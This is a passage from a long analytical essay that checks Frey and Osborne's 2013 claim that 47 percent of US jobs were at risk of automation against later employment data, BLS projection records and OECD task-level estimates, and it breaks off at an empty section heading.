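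Newspapers had some basis for reporting that 47 percent of jobs would go, since the paper's bolder passages can be read that way. Frey and Osborne also helped present the scores to the public in a form that encouraged this reading. They worked with the BBC in 2015 on an online tool called "Will a robot take your job?", which looked up the user's occupation, according to a case study for the REF, Britain's assessment of university research. Frey told the SuperDataScience podcast in 2025 that they had not expected the "media storm".

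Frey and Osborne have described their study in different ways. In 2018 they denied that it was a prediction. In 2020 Frey told the New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there", but insisted that jobs at risk of automation are not the same as jobs that will be automated. By 2023 they described the 47 percent as jobs that "could be automated in principle", in the Oxford Martin School's *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*.

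Frey and Osborne have also argued that 47 percent is not extraordinarily high. In 1900, more than 40 percent of the U.S. workforce was in agriculture, and now less than 2 percent is. That shows how much work machines can eventually take over, but the change took most of a century, and the paper's estimate was for "perhaps a decade or two".

Frey and Osborne's journal version went online three years after the working paper, ahead of publication in 2017, and described the time horizon in the same words. Counting from 2013 is still fairer, because the labels date from that year and the job numbers from 2010. A horizon of one decade therefore ended in 2023, and one of two decades ends in 2033.

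## What happened to the occupations marked as at risk

US employers have about 23 million more people on their payrolls than in 2013. That does not refute Frey and Osborne's 47 percent figure, which was about what machines could do. But if their scores were accurate and technology strongly influenced jobs, occupations with high scores should at least have grown more slowly than the others. They did, slightly. Most of the difference came from office and sales work, where, well before 2013, economists already expected computers to replace people.

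### The first five years

Coelli and Borland compared the scores with employment growth between 2013 and 2018 in 701 US occupations, giving larger occupations more weight. Employment grew by about 7.4 percent in the high-risk occupations and 10.9 percent in the rest. If the scores were unrelated to employment growth, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide about 15 times in 100, so the gap is weak evidence that high-risk occupations grew more slowly.

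The relationship is clearer when measured with each occupation's exact score instead of the high-risk label. Occupations that scored 1 grew 6.6 percentage points less, on average, than those that scored 0, and chance alone would produce a relationship this strong less than 1 percent of the time. But the scores accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth.

Coelli and Borland then asked whether the scores added anything to a simpler classification of occupations by whether the work is routine and whether it is manual or cognitive. The growth figures below follow from their results.

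| Group | Typical occupations | Share of jobs at high risk | Employment growth, 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine cognitive | Managers, professionals, technicians | 12% | 12% |
| Routine cognitive | Office and sales workers | 81% | 1% |
| Routine manual | Factory workers, drivers | 61% | 11% |
| Non-routine manual | Cooks, cleaners, guards, carers | 49% | 12% |

Within these groups, the difference between a score of 1 and a score of 0 shrank to 2.7 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this data. The four groups alone accounted for 8.2 percent of the variation in growth, and adding the scores raised that to 8.4 percent.

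The table shows why the scores added so little. They match the older classification for clerks and salespeople, whose employment grew slowly. They differ from it for service work. Frey and Osborne put about half of the jobs in kitchens, cleaning, security and personal care at high risk, yet employment in this group grew as fast as in the professions. The number of personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people with daily life, rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million in five years. The older classification was also wrong about routine manual work, where employment grew by 11 percent.

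Coelli and Borland got much the same result with routine task intensity, an older index of how far an occupation consists of repetitive, rule-following work. Starting the comparison in 2010, the year of Frey and Osborne's employment figures, also made no difference. For employment in these years, the existing frameworks did better than the new scores, although Frey and Osborne had written in their journal article that such frameworks "seem inadequate" for technology that goes beyond routine tasks.

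Another test concerned manual dexterity, which the theory treated as an obstacle to automation, though the scores mostly did not reflect this. Occupations in the lowest third for dexterity and work in cramped spaces grew by 6.3 points less than those in the middle third, as the theory suggests. But occupations in the top third did not grow faster than those in the middle third, so Coelli and Borland call the evidence inconclusive.

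ITIF's *Oops*, a blog post from a Washington think tank that favours automation, extended the comparison to the end of 2021. It reported a correlation of 0.26 between risk scores and job losses, so the scores accounted for about 7 percent of the variation. The post gave more prominence to two examples: employment had grown by 16.4 percent among insurance underwriters, who had one of the highest scores, and shrunk by 8.9 percent among recreational therapists, who had the lowest. Two occupations out of 702 are poor evidence, and ITIF could have made the opposite case with telemarketers, who scored at least as high as underwriters and whose employment has fallen by three-quarters since 2013.

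### Twelve years of employment figures

Two editions of the US employer survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages*, allow a longer comparison. The 2014 edition gives employment for May 2013, and the 2026 edition gives it for May 2025.

| Occupation | Score | Employees, 2013 | Employees, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 231,900 | 58,430 | −75% |
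| Data entry keyers | 0.99 | 207,660 | 127,080 | −39% |
| Bank tellers | 0.98 | 527,680 | 329,480 | −38% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 0.98 | 1,586,380 | 1,373,680 | −13% |
| Cashiers | 0.97 | 3,343,470 | 3,089,410 | −8% |
| Insurance underwriters | 0.99 | 92,540 | 105,420 | +14% |
| Accountants and auditors | 0.94 | 1,168,330 | 1,449,500 | +24% |
| Restaurant cooks | 0.96 | 1,057,550 | 1,409,890 | +33% |
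| Paralegals | 0.94 | 271,320 | 392,880 | +45% |
| Personal care and home health aides | 0.74 and 0.39 | 1,942,180 | 4,305,810 | +122% |
| All occupations | | 132,588,810 | 155,495,730 | +17% |

For the last occupation, the table adds together the 2013 figures for personal care aides and home health aides, because the 2025 survey has a single code for both. Frey and Osborne put only personal care aides at high risk. The Bureau also changed its method between the two surveys and now uses a statistical model to fill in workplaces that it did not survey or that did not answer. Small differences may therefore come from the new method, but it is very unlikely to explain the loss of three-quarters of all telemarketers. Neither survey covers the first two years of the pandemic, because the oldest answers in the 2025 figures date from November 2022.

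An occupation had to grow by 17 percent to keep its share of all jobs. Underwriters' share fell slightly, though much less than their trade press had led them to expect. Insurance Business' *Robots taking over jobs* had put their probability of "being replaced by robots" at 98.9 percent. Accountants, cooks and paralegals all increased their share despite risk scores of 0.94 or more.

Anyone can pick ten occupations to suit an argument, so it is worth looking at a group defined by its score. Core77's *What's the Likelihood That Your Job Will Be Automated in the Future* reprinted a list of the 12 occupations that scored 0.99. Three are small manual trades, and one, mathematical technicians, no longer has its own code. The other eight are white-collar jobs:

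| Occupation scoring 0.99 | Change in employees, 2013–2025 |
|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −75% |
| Data entry keyers | −39% |
| New accounts clerks | −35% |
| Library technicians | −28% |
| Title examiners | −9% |
| Tax preparers | +13% |
| Insurance underwriters | +14% |
| Cargo and freight agents | +32% |

Together these eight occupations shrank by 30 percent, from 880,000 employees to 619,000. Excluding telemarketers, they shrank by 14 percent. Eight of the 12 occupations with Frey and Osborne's lowest risk scores are in health and social care, and together those eight grew by 30 percent.

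The ranking therefore looks better at its extremes than on average across 701 occupations. But the comparison at the extremes is between clerical work and health care. Even without a machine-learning model, a forecaster in 2013 could have expected clerical work to shrink because it was routine, and health care to grow because the population was ageing.

Employment can also fall for reasons unrelated to automation. Employment of recreational therapists, who had the lowest score of all, fell by 20 percent between 2013 and 2025. Employment of childcare workers, whom the Oxford group had labelled as impossible to automate, fell by 13 percent. Machines are an unlikely cause of either decline, but they are part of the cause for cashiers. In *Cashiers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics says it expects the occupation to keep shrinking because of self-service checkouts and online shopping. Online shopping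 moves work from the till to warehouses and delivery vans, so the fall in cashier jobs overstates the number of jobs lost to machines.

### Whether automation shrinks an occupation at all

The weak link between scores and employment has two possible explanations. The scores may have been high for the wrong occupations, or automation may have little effect on the number of jobs even in the occupations where it happens. A researcher needs to know how automated each occupation became to distinguish between the two.

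Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. Pay, employment and two metrics that other researchers had designed to predict automation explained about 15 percent of the variation in how automated jobs were. The 25 most useful of O\*NET's ordinary job descriptions explained about 55 percent, and adding the two automation metrics explained little more.

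Those 25 descriptions are mundane. The strongest predictor of automation is whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work, according to Hanson's Overcoming Bias post on the study, *No Recent Automation Revolution*. Another is how important it is to repeat the same tasks. The descriptions that best predicted automation did not change over the 20 years, although a new kind of technology should have begun to reach new kinds of job. Scholl and Hanson concluded that no automation revolution was yet visible.

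They also found that, on average, pay and employment did not change in jobs that became more automated. If that is right, employment figures are a poor test of the Oxford scores. Software may have taken over much of the work of underwriters and paralegals since 2013, while insurers and law firms hired more of them because they had more business to handle.

This finding calls for some caution because expert reports are a rough measure, and errors in a measure make real relationships harder to detect. Hanson also suspects that changes in language hide some of the increase in automation. An office full of networked computers might have seemed highly automated to an expert in 1999 and ordinary in 2019. An average across all jobs can also hide large effects in a few, such as those where firms installed robots.

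Scholl and Hanson claimed more than their data support when they wrote that workers have "little to fear" even if a revolution comes. Two decades without job losses from familiar kinds of automation are limited evidence about an unfamiliar kind. In May 2025 Hanson added a note that five more years of data had not changed the results much, but those data include at most the first two or three years of widely available chatbots.

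### Copies of the method in other countries

Other researchers applied Frey and Osborne's scores to their own countries. Coelli and Borland list studies of Australia, Britain, Finland, Germany, Japan, Norway, Singapore and South Africa, as well as a World Bank report on 40 developing countries. Most of these researchers reproduced the scores' faults and also assumed that an accountant or a cook does the same work abroad as in the United States.

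The Australian estimate that drew the most attention has a clear deadline. CEDA's *Australia's future workforce?* (2015), from a think tank called the Committee for Economic Development of Australia, gave a window of 10 to 15 years, so the deadline falls between 2025 and 2030. The event it predicted is less clear, because CEDA described the same modelling in several ways:

- The report itself, in a passage that Ross Dawson's *40-50% of jobs are at risk of being lost to automation* quotes, gave 40 percent of current jobs a probability above 0.7 of being "computerised or automated".
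- CEDA's summary of the report described almost five million jobs that faced a high probability of "being replaced by computers".
- The press release, CEDA's *More than five million Aussie jobs gone in 10 to 15 years* (2015), raised the number to more than five million and lowered the probability to a "moderate to high likelihood of disappearing". The headline dropped the probability altogether.

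The report gave a probability that computers could take over the work, but the headline was about jobs that would no longer exist, so the verdict depends on which version is judged. The headline has failed at the near end of its window. If five million jobs were to go at a steady rate over 15 years, more than three million would have gone by 2025, but more Australians had jobs in 2025 than in 2015. New jobs could have replaced lost ones, and testing that would require following the occupations that CEDA's modellers placed above 0.7. In the United States, most of the comparable occupations have shrunk slowly or grown. The period covered by the report's own forecast does not end until 2030.

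In a second Australian estimate from the same year, *Mechanical boon*, a research paper from the government's industry department, put the share of jobs highly susceptible to automation at 44 percent (Edmonds and Bradley, 2015). Its summary gives no deadline, so the estimate cannot be checked as a forecast. The paper also found that the susceptibility of Australian jobs had been falling as machines replaced the more automatable ones. Individual industries that modernised their workforces accounted for 81 percent of the change. Occupations with high scores were therefore already in decline before anyone published the scores. A later fall in their employment is weak evidence of foresight, because a forecaster who extended the existing trend would also have expected it.

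### Writers, designers and therapists

The Oxford scores were also wrong about which jobs new technology would reach first, though this error barely shows in employment figures. Osborne wrote on slides published by the Future of Life Institute that "we find creative jobs to be non-automatable." Writers, editors and graphic designers all scored below 0.1, and the Oxford group labelled fashion designers, therapists and clergy as impossible to automate. Restaurant cooks scored 0.96. A decade later, software could draft an article or an illustration in seconds, but no machine could run an ordinary restaurant kitchen.

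Strictly, these ratings have not failed, because they covered all of an occupation's tasks, and a program that drafts articles does not interview witnesses or check a source's story. The expected order was wrong, however, because it placed the automation of creative work long after that of transport, office and factory work.

Part of the 2013 ranking still holds. Data entry and bookkeeping scored high, and they are also easy to automate with software that reads and writes. But the scores were too low for much of the creative work that people do at a screen, and too high for service work that needs hands, such as cooking and waiting tables. The second error is consistent with Anthropic's 2026 estimate that robots can do most physical tasks only in limited settings.

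In their 2023 reappraisal, Frey and Osborne partly defend their view of creative work. In a passage that Fortune (2023) quotes, they write that AI does best when people know what to optimise, such as the score in a video game, and ask what anyone would optimise to generate something entirely new. Frey told the magazine that generative AI was suited to "sequels rather than breakthroughs". He was judging the models of 2023, so his view is weak evidence about later ones.

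Even if Frey was right about originality, the defence reveals a fault in the scores. O\*NET rates the originality needed for the most demanding parts of a job, but most paid writing and design develops existing ideas more than it creates new ones. A copywriter may have one new idea a month and spend the rest of it adapting that idea for leaflets, websites and emails. Software that can only rework existing ideas could still take over most of that copywriter's hours.

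The reappraisal predicted that creative workers would face more competition rather than automation. Frey (2023) summarised the effect in *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, saying that the technology can turn a poor writer into an average one. More people can then compete for the same work, and pay may fall. Firms would mostly keep a person in charge because the software produces fabricated information.

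For jobs that depend on dealing with people, the reappraisal shifted the emphasis from skills such as persuasion to whether people meet in person. Frey argued that "if a task can be done remotely, it can also be potentially automated." Work based on long-standing relationships would stay with humans, while brief, transactional work was more at risk. Osborne added that firms would first use generative AI where mistakes do little harm, as in customer service, and would be slower to use it in driving.

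This boundary is a problem for any method that gives each occupation a single score. One therapist may see the same clients in person for years, while another answers messages from strangers through an app. They share a job title and O\*NET ratings, so the Oxford model gives them the same score, although by the reasoning of 2023 the second job is far more exposed.

We cannot yet tell from employment figures how much the error matters. Between 2013 and 2025 the number of employed writers and authors rose by 10 percent and graphic designers by 2 percent, while editors fell by 7 percent and journalists by 19 percent. All four lagged behind total employment, which grew by 17 percent. But the survey behind these figures leaves out the self-employed, who do much of the work in these fields and may be the first to lose commissions. Newspapers also began to decline long before generative AI, and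 the 2025 figures include answers from late 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared. Therapists show no sign of trouble so far, as the number of employed marriage and family therapists more than doubled.

### What is not due until 2033

Enough time has passed to judge some of Frey and Osborne's claims. They said computers would replace workers in the highest-scoring occupations "relatively soon". Twelve years is more than half of their longest horizon, and several of those occupations employ more people than before. At least up to 2018, the scores have predicted which occupations would shrink no better than the older idea that routine work is most at risk. The expectation that creative work would be among the last affected has also proved wrong.

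Their general argument that computers would move beyond routine tasks looks better now than it did in 2018, because generative AI does work that nobody could reduce to explicit rules. But their model misidentified many of the occupations where this would happen first.

The 47 percent figure is still unsettled on the longer reading of the paper's wording, which runs to 2033. Osborne once gave an earlier date, describing the scores as predicting "automatability by 2030" on slides published by QUT, an Australian university. A machine that does all of the work of a cook, a waiter or an accountant could settle the matter, even if no employer buys it.

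Readers who took the figure as a forecast of job losses can already judge how far off it is for particular occupations. Cashier jobs have fallen by about 0.7 percent a year since 2013, and at that rate 2.9 million would remain in 2033. For the 2013 number to halve by then, cashier jobs would have to fall by more than 7 percent a year from 2025. The forecast is much closer for data entry keyers. If their recent decline continues, about 92,000 will remain in 2033, less than half as many as in 2013.

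## Official projections as a benchmark

BLS publishes ten-year projections for about 800 occupations and occasionally checks old ones against what happened. These checks show roughly how accurate a careful projection can be. They also show how often an occupation shrinks as fast as the more dramatic forecasts imply.

### How BLS builds a projection

Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, explains the method, which comes down to four steps:

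1. *Labour force.* BLS estimates how many people will be working or looking for work, using population projections and trends in participation.
2. *Output.* A model of the whole economy gives total output, and BLS works out how much consumers and foreign buyers will want from each industry.
3. *Industry employment.* BLS estimates how much labour each industry will need to produce that output.
4. *Occupations.* A table called the National Employment Matrix gives each occupation's share of the jobs in each industry. BLS adjusts these shares for expected changes and adds up the results.

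In 2019, for example, 13.9 percent of airline workers were reservation and ticket agents. Suppose airlines employ 500,000 people and BLS expects them to employ 550,000 in ten years. If the agents keep their share, their number rises from 69,500 to 76,450. If BLS expects booking websites to cut that share to 11 percent, the number of agents falls to 60,500. An occupation whose share falls can still grow if its industry grows fast enough.

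The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) assumes full employment in the target year and technological progress at its historical pace, and it does not try to predict recessions. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* therefore describes the projections as what to expect if the assumptions hold, not as a forecast. Career advisers and education planners use them as forecasts anyway, so it is fair to judge them by their accuracy.

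### Twenty-seven vulnerable occupations

In a 2022 article for BLS, Michael Handel compared the projections with the literature on automation. He collected the occupations that four widely read works gave as examples of vulnerable jobs: Frey and Osborne's study, the McKinsey Global Institute's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, and the books *The Second Machine Age* and *Rise of the Robots*. The 27 occupations on his list made up about a fifth of all US jobs. Earlier computers had barely affected ten of them, such as cleaners, interpreters and fast-food workers. Office software or the internet had already affected the other 17, such as cashiers and loan officers.

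| | Growth, 1999–2009 | Projected, 2008–18 | Actual, 2008–18 | Projected, 2019–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten newly vulnerable occupations | 10.4% | 8.7% | 13.9% | 5.8% |
| Seventeen already affected | 7.1% | 7.1% | 2.7% | −1.8% |
| All 27 | 8.5% | 7.8% | 7.5% | 1.6% |
| All US occupations | 10.5% | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.7% |

Employment in the 27 occupations combined grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, almost exactly as projected, and their share of all jobs stayed near 21 percent. Handel found no widespread job losses and judged that the projections had performed strongly for the group as a whole.

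Much of that success was luck, because BLS's errors cancelled out. Its projections were about five points too low for the ten newly vulnerable occupations and about four points too high for the other 17. BLS also overestimated total employment growth. It expected the 27 occupations to grow more slowly than the average occupation, but they grew faster. If their share of jobs had fallen as projected, they would have had almost a million fewer jobs in 2018.

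Some of the largest errors concerned jobs that robots were expected to take. In 2012 a San Francisco company demonstrated a machine that reportedly made 350 hamburgers an hour, but fast-food employment grew by 30 percent over the decade, twice as fast as projected. BLS expected the number of labourers who move freight and stock to fall slightly, but it rose by 27.5 percent, perhaps because of online shopping. Robot vacuum cleaners, sold since 2002, had no visible effect on the number of maids.

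For the 26 occupations with complete figures, the median gap between projected and actual growth was about 13 percentage points. BLS got the direction wrong for ten of them, although employment in two of those hardly changed.

### Telemarketers and programmers

Seven of the 27 occupations had shrunk by more than 5 percent between 1999 and 2009. BLS expected the decline to slow down or reverse in all seven:

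| Occupation | Change, 1999–2009 | Projected, 2008–18 | Actual, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −36.6% | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| Ticket agents | −35.9% | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Computer programmers | −30.4% | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Journalists | −19.6% | −6.3% | −28.3% |
| Welders | −16.6% | −2.3% | −0.9% |
| Surgeons | −8.0% | +17.0% | −30.0% |
| Retail supervisors | −6.0% | +5.2% | −8.1% |

Assuming that each occupation would repeat its change from the previous decade would have been more accurate than the BLS projections for every occupation except welders. The comparison is a little rough because the older figures leave out the self-employed. That rule would also have failed badly for some growing occupations. The number of interpreters almost tripled in the earlier decade and then grew by 49 percent, while BLS had projected 22 percent.

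The projection for telemarketers is the clearest failure. BLS researchers attribute most of the decline in their number to do-not-call registers and caller ID, which don't automate the telemarketer's work. Both already existed when BLS made the projection. Two years later BLS was even more optimistic. According to Atalay, it projected 7 percent growth from 2010 to 2020, but the number fell by almost half. The projection for 2019 to 2029 was a decline from 136,900 to 117,500. Employers had only 58,430 telemarketers in May 2025, so the number would have to double in four years for that projection to come true.

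The programmers are a different case, because much of the error may lie in job titles. Employers can call someone who writes software a programmer or a software engineer, and the official statistics count the two separately. Adding the two groups together, from figures in Handel's article, almost removes the error:

| Occupation | Jobs in 2008 | Projected for 2018 | Actual in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
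| Computer programmers | 426,700 | 414,400 | 250,300 |
| Software engineers | 909,600 | 1,204,900 | 1,365,500 |
| Both | 1,336,300 | 1,619,300 | 1,615,800 |

There were 164,100 fewer programmers than BLS projected and 160,600 more software engineers. BLS therefore projected the combined number accurately but misjudged how these workers would be classified between the two occupations.

The fall in programmers may have been more than a change of label. When Handel listed the largest job losses, he left out occupations that he knew or believed had shrunk because of changes in how occupations were coded, but he kept programmers in. BLS researchers also name offshoring as the main reason they expect the occupation to keep shrinking. Employers may have replaced people who only write code with people who also design systems. In either case, the 41 percent fall is poor evidence that software work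 was disappearing.

### How often an occupation collapses

Handel also calculated a base rate, or how often steep declines happened in the past. An occupation that loses 25 percent of its jobs in one decade and 25 percent of the remainder in the next keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or 56 percent, of its original jobs, a decline of 44 percent in 20 years. To shrink by 47 percent, it would have to lose 27 percent per decade.

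Between 1999 and 2018, only 15 percent of occupations shrank by at least 25 percent per decade, and they held 9 percent of all jobs at the start. Such declines were rarer in large occupations. Among occupations with more than 250,000 jobs, those that shrank this fast held about 5 percent of the jobs, compared with 13 percent among occupations with fewer than 50,000. About half of all jobs were in occupations that grew or shrank by no more than 10 percent per decade.

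This base rate helps in judging forecasts about a particular occupation, though it does not refute Frey and Osborne's feasibility estimate. Large occupations rarely lost almost half their jobs even during two decades of computerisation, offshoring and growing trade. A forecast of such a loss in 20 years may still be right, but it needs specific evidence, such as a decline that has already begun, as it has for data entry keyers and bank tellers.

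Most of the occupations with the largest losses shrank because of older technology. Word processors and typists lost 80 percent of their jobs and switchboard operators lost 71 percent, decades after the inventions that reduced the need for them. The occupations that shrank by more than 5 percent lost 8.5 million jobs, equal to 7.4 percent of employment in 1999, while the rest gained more than 28 million.

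### What BLS found when it checked itself

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published three sets of projections between 2013 and 2018. It has evaluated two of them, in the *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2012 to 2022 and the one for 2014 to 2024. The table also includes the BLS evaluation of the set that Handel used.

| Period | Direction right | Total growth, projected | Total growth, actual | Share error, BLS | Share error, baseline |
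|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–18 | 78% of occupations | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| 2012–22 | 77% of major groups | 10.8% | 13.2% | 17.1 | 17.8 |
| 2014–24 | 86% of major groups | 6.5% | 12.9% | 19.6 | 21.1 |

The share error adds up the gaps, in percentage points, between each detailed occupation's projected and actual share of all jobs. The baseline assumes that every occupation keeps its share. A job projected in the wrong occupation counts twice, once in the occupation that has too few jobs and once in the one that has too many, so half the total is the percentage of jobs in the wrong occupation. For 2024 that was about 10 percent for BLS and between 10 and 11 percent for the baseline. BLS's error was smaller than the baseline's in all three periods, but only by 4 to 7 percent.

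The figures for direction are also less impressive than they seem. A forecast that all 22 major groups would grow between 2014 and 2024 would have been right for 18 of them, or 82 percent. BLS was right for 19, or 86 percent. For 2008 to 2018, it did hardly better than a coin toss, at 52 percent, in projecting which occupations would grow faster than the economy as a whole.

BLS did better than the baseline on some of the groups that matter most for automation. Its share error in 2024 was 0.29 points for production workers, compared with 0.84 for the baseline, and 1.44 points for office workers, compared with 2.07. It foresaw part of the long shift away from factory and office work but often misjudged individual occupations.

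The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) made errors in both directions when projecting total employment. It made the 2008–18 projections during a recession and expected a faster recovery than the one that followed. Its projections for 2022 and 2024 were then too low. For 2022, BLS underestimated the labour force by only 0.5 percent, so that was not the main problem, and unemployment was also lower than expected. BLS's *Industry Projections Evaluation* shows that the 2024 projection was 9.4 million jobs too low. Among growing sectors, the largest percentage error was in transport and warehousing, where BLS projected 4.8 million jobs and the actual number was 6.7 million.

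The third set, for 2016 to 2026, has not reached its end date, but it also looks too low. *BLS Releases New Employment Projections (2016-26)* (Price, 2017) quotes a projected total of 167.6 million jobs in 2026, and BLS already counted 170.3 million in 2025.

Earlier evaluations also found a mixed record. Veneri (1997) found that BLS had correctly projected the direction of change for all nine major groups up to 1995, but that its projections were too low for six of them. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, concluded that BLS had projected broad trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate over time.

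### Do the projections lag behind technology?

Frey and Osborne argued that Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projections lag behind technological developments. If so, BLS should have overestimated employment in occupations that new technology could affect. Handel's figures through 2018 give little support for this. The ten newly vulnerable occupations grew faster than projected, and the other 17 occupations made up 11.4 percent of all jobs, against a projected 11.5 percent. But few employers were using advanced AI before 2018, so this was an easy test for BLS.

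Atalay's results are more favourable to Frey and Osborne. He compared several forecasts with changes in occupations' shares of employment between 2010 and 2019. The BLS projections accounted for 25.6 percent of the variation and Frey and Osborne's scores for 18.5 percent. Adding the scores to the projections explained another 8.3 percent, so the scores contained information that BLS had not used.

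That 18.5 percent is far higher than the 2.4 percent Coelli and Borland found for 2013 to 2018. The main reason is probably that Atalay used broader categories, such as one for all secretaries and administrative assistants, so errors about individual occupations partly cancelled out. The extra information may also have little to do with AI. The scores correlated at 0.79 with a measure of how routine each occupation was, and BLS could have improved its projections simply by expecting routine work to keep shrinking.

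BLS now considers AI explicitly, but it changes its projections only when it finds convincing evidence. For 2024 to 2034 it projects growth of 3.1 percent in total employment. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) lists occupations that AI and other information technology are likely to affect:

| Occupation | Projected change, 2024–34 |
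|---|---|
| Data scientists | +33.5% |
| Software developers | +15.8% |
| Claims adjusters | −5.1% |
| Customer service representatives | −5.5% |
| Legal secretaries | −5.8% |
| Procurement clerks | −8.7% |

The steepest projected fall on the full list, for procurement clerks, is about a third of the 25 percent per decade that marks a rare collapse. The newest projections, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), are similarly cautious. They show office and administrative employment falling by 4 percent between 2025 and 2035, a loss of 752,100 jobs, while total employment grows by 3.5 percent.

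BLS says it assumes ordinary technological progress because employers take time to put new tools to use, but it acknowledges that AI could make progress faster than in the past. Given its record with telemarketers and journalists, the greater risk is probably that BLS underestimates declines already under way.

There is some early evidence of this. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses* reports that employment in 18 occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing with the health sector, the decline was 1.6 percent. One year is too short to establish a trend, especially in a survey that blurs recent changes. But if employment in the other 17 occupations kept falling at that rate, it would be down by 15 percent after a decade,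 a much steeper decline than BLS projects even for procurement clerks.

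## Estimates built from tasks instead of whole occupations

An official projection treats all bookkeepers alike, whether they spend the day alone with invoices or in meetings with clients. Task-level estimates start from what each person does. They usually put the share of jobs at high risk below the 47 percent estimated from whole occupations, but they vary. Researchers using the same international survey of workers have arrived at 9, 14 and 30 percent.

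### How workers' answers turned 47 percent into 9

Arntz and colleagues used the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), in which the OECD asks people about their education, their abilities and what they do at work. The survey doesn't cover whether a machine could do that work, so Arntz and colleagues took Frey and Osborne's scores and looked for the tasks that tend to go with high ones.

One difficulty was that the survey data placed each worker only in a broad occupational group, which could cover many of the 702 occupations that Frey and Osborne had scored. Arntz and colleagues dealt with this in five steps:

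1. They copied each American respondent once for every Oxford score that could apply and gave each copy one of those scores. The copies started with equal weights that added up to one person.
2. They fitted an equation that predicts the score from the person's tasks, along with education, pay, sex, industry and size of firm.
3. They gave more weight to the copies whose scores were closest to the prediction.
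4. They fitted the equation again with the new weights, and repeated this until the weights settled.
5. They used the final equation to predict a score for each person's job and counted the jobs that scored at least 0.7.

In the United States, 9 percent of jobs passed that line. Most of the others moved towards the middle of the scale, so few jobs looked either very safe or very risky.

In the equation, a job's score rises if the work involves selling, exchanging information or using the hands, and falls if it involves influencing other people, cooperating with colleagues or needing a high level of education. The result for manual work repeats the odd pattern in the Oxford scores, which were also higher for jobs that need skilled hands. A weakness of the whole approach is that Arntz and colleagues had new information about what workers do but none about what machines can do, so any mistakes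 in the Oxford labels could pass into their equation.

### One occupation, two figures

Arntz and colleagues illustrate the difference with bookkeeping clerks, whom Frey and Osborne scored at 0.98. In a separate American survey with detailed job titles, only 24 percent of these clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Among retail salespeople, who scored 0.92, the share was 4 percent.

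Take 100 bookkeeping clerks who match that survey. The task-level scores in this table are invented:

| | Occupation-level score | Task-level score |
|---|---|---|
| 24 clerks who work alone | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 76 clerks who deal with people | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Share at high risk (0.7 or more) | 100% | 24% |

The average score falls by a little over a third, but the share at high risk falls by three-quarters, because most of the clerks end up just below the cut-off. As with the Oxford scores, a lot depends on where that cut-off is set. If the 24 solitary clerks had scored 0.69 instead of 0.80, the share at high risk would be zero.

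It is also debatable how well contact with people protects a job from automation. A clerk who asks a colleague for a missing receipt is dealing with a person, but software can send the same request. An online shop sells to customers without chatting to them, so it doesn't need a machine that can chat. The survey records how people work now, but a firm can reorganise a job before automating it.

### Differences between countries

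Arntz and colleagues applied the American equation to 20 other countries. The share of jobs at risk again averaged 9 percent, ranging from 6 percent in South Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Germany and Austria. An earlier study that applied the Oxford scores directly to German occupations had estimated that 59 percent of jobs were at risk.

Two other German figures are close to the 12 percent. Researchers using a different method estimated 15 percent, and 13 percent of employees in a survey thought machines were likely to replace their job. The survey is weak support, since employees may know little about the technology even if they know their own work well.

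The mix of industries and occupations explained little of the difference in automation risk between most countries and the United States, while education explained more. Austrians did fewer automatable tasks than Americans with the same education, but the larger share of Austrians with low or medium qualifications more than offset this.

A low score can also mean that automation has already happened. Countries that invested more in information technology had fewer jobs at high risk, perhaps because machines had already taken over the easiest tasks there. A high national figure may therefore mean that firms have yet to automate tasks that existing technology could do.

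### From 9 percent to 14

Two years later, the OECD published a second estimate from the same survey, *Automation, skills use and training* (2018), by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini. They aimed to stay closer to the Oxford method by using finer occupational codes and survey questions that matched the three bottlenecks. According to a conference presentation of the same title (Quintini, 2019), the Canadian part of the survey had detailed occupational codes, so they could identify respondents in the occupations that the Oxford group had labelled. They fitted their model to those Canadians and used it to predict the risk for workers elsewhere.

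Across 32 countries, 14 percent of jobs had an automation risk above 70 percent. According to MIT's *OECD estimates 14% of jobs at high risk of automation* (2023), another 32 percent had a risk between 50 and 70 percent, and 26 percent were at low risk. Nedelkoska and Quintini expected the jobs in the 50 to 70 percent band to change substantially but not to disappear. That is a reasonable guess, but the model doesn't estimate how much a job will change. A score of 0.6 means there is a 60 percent probability that the job is automatable, not that 60 percent of its tasks are.

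The OECD summarised the result more loosely in a policy brief, OECD (2018), under a heading which stated that "only one in seven jobs may be lost to automation". The one in seven, or 14 percent, refers to jobs that machines could probably do rather than jobs that would be lost.

The two OECD estimates look fairly close on average but differ sharply for some countries. Arntz and colleagues put Norway at about 10 percent and Slovakia at about 11, while Nedelkoska and Quintini put Norway at 6.5 percent and Slovakia at 34.6. Both teams used workers' answers to the same survey and started from the judgements made in Oxford, so the gap must come mostly from how they built their models.

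### Did the drop come from varied jobs or coarse groups?

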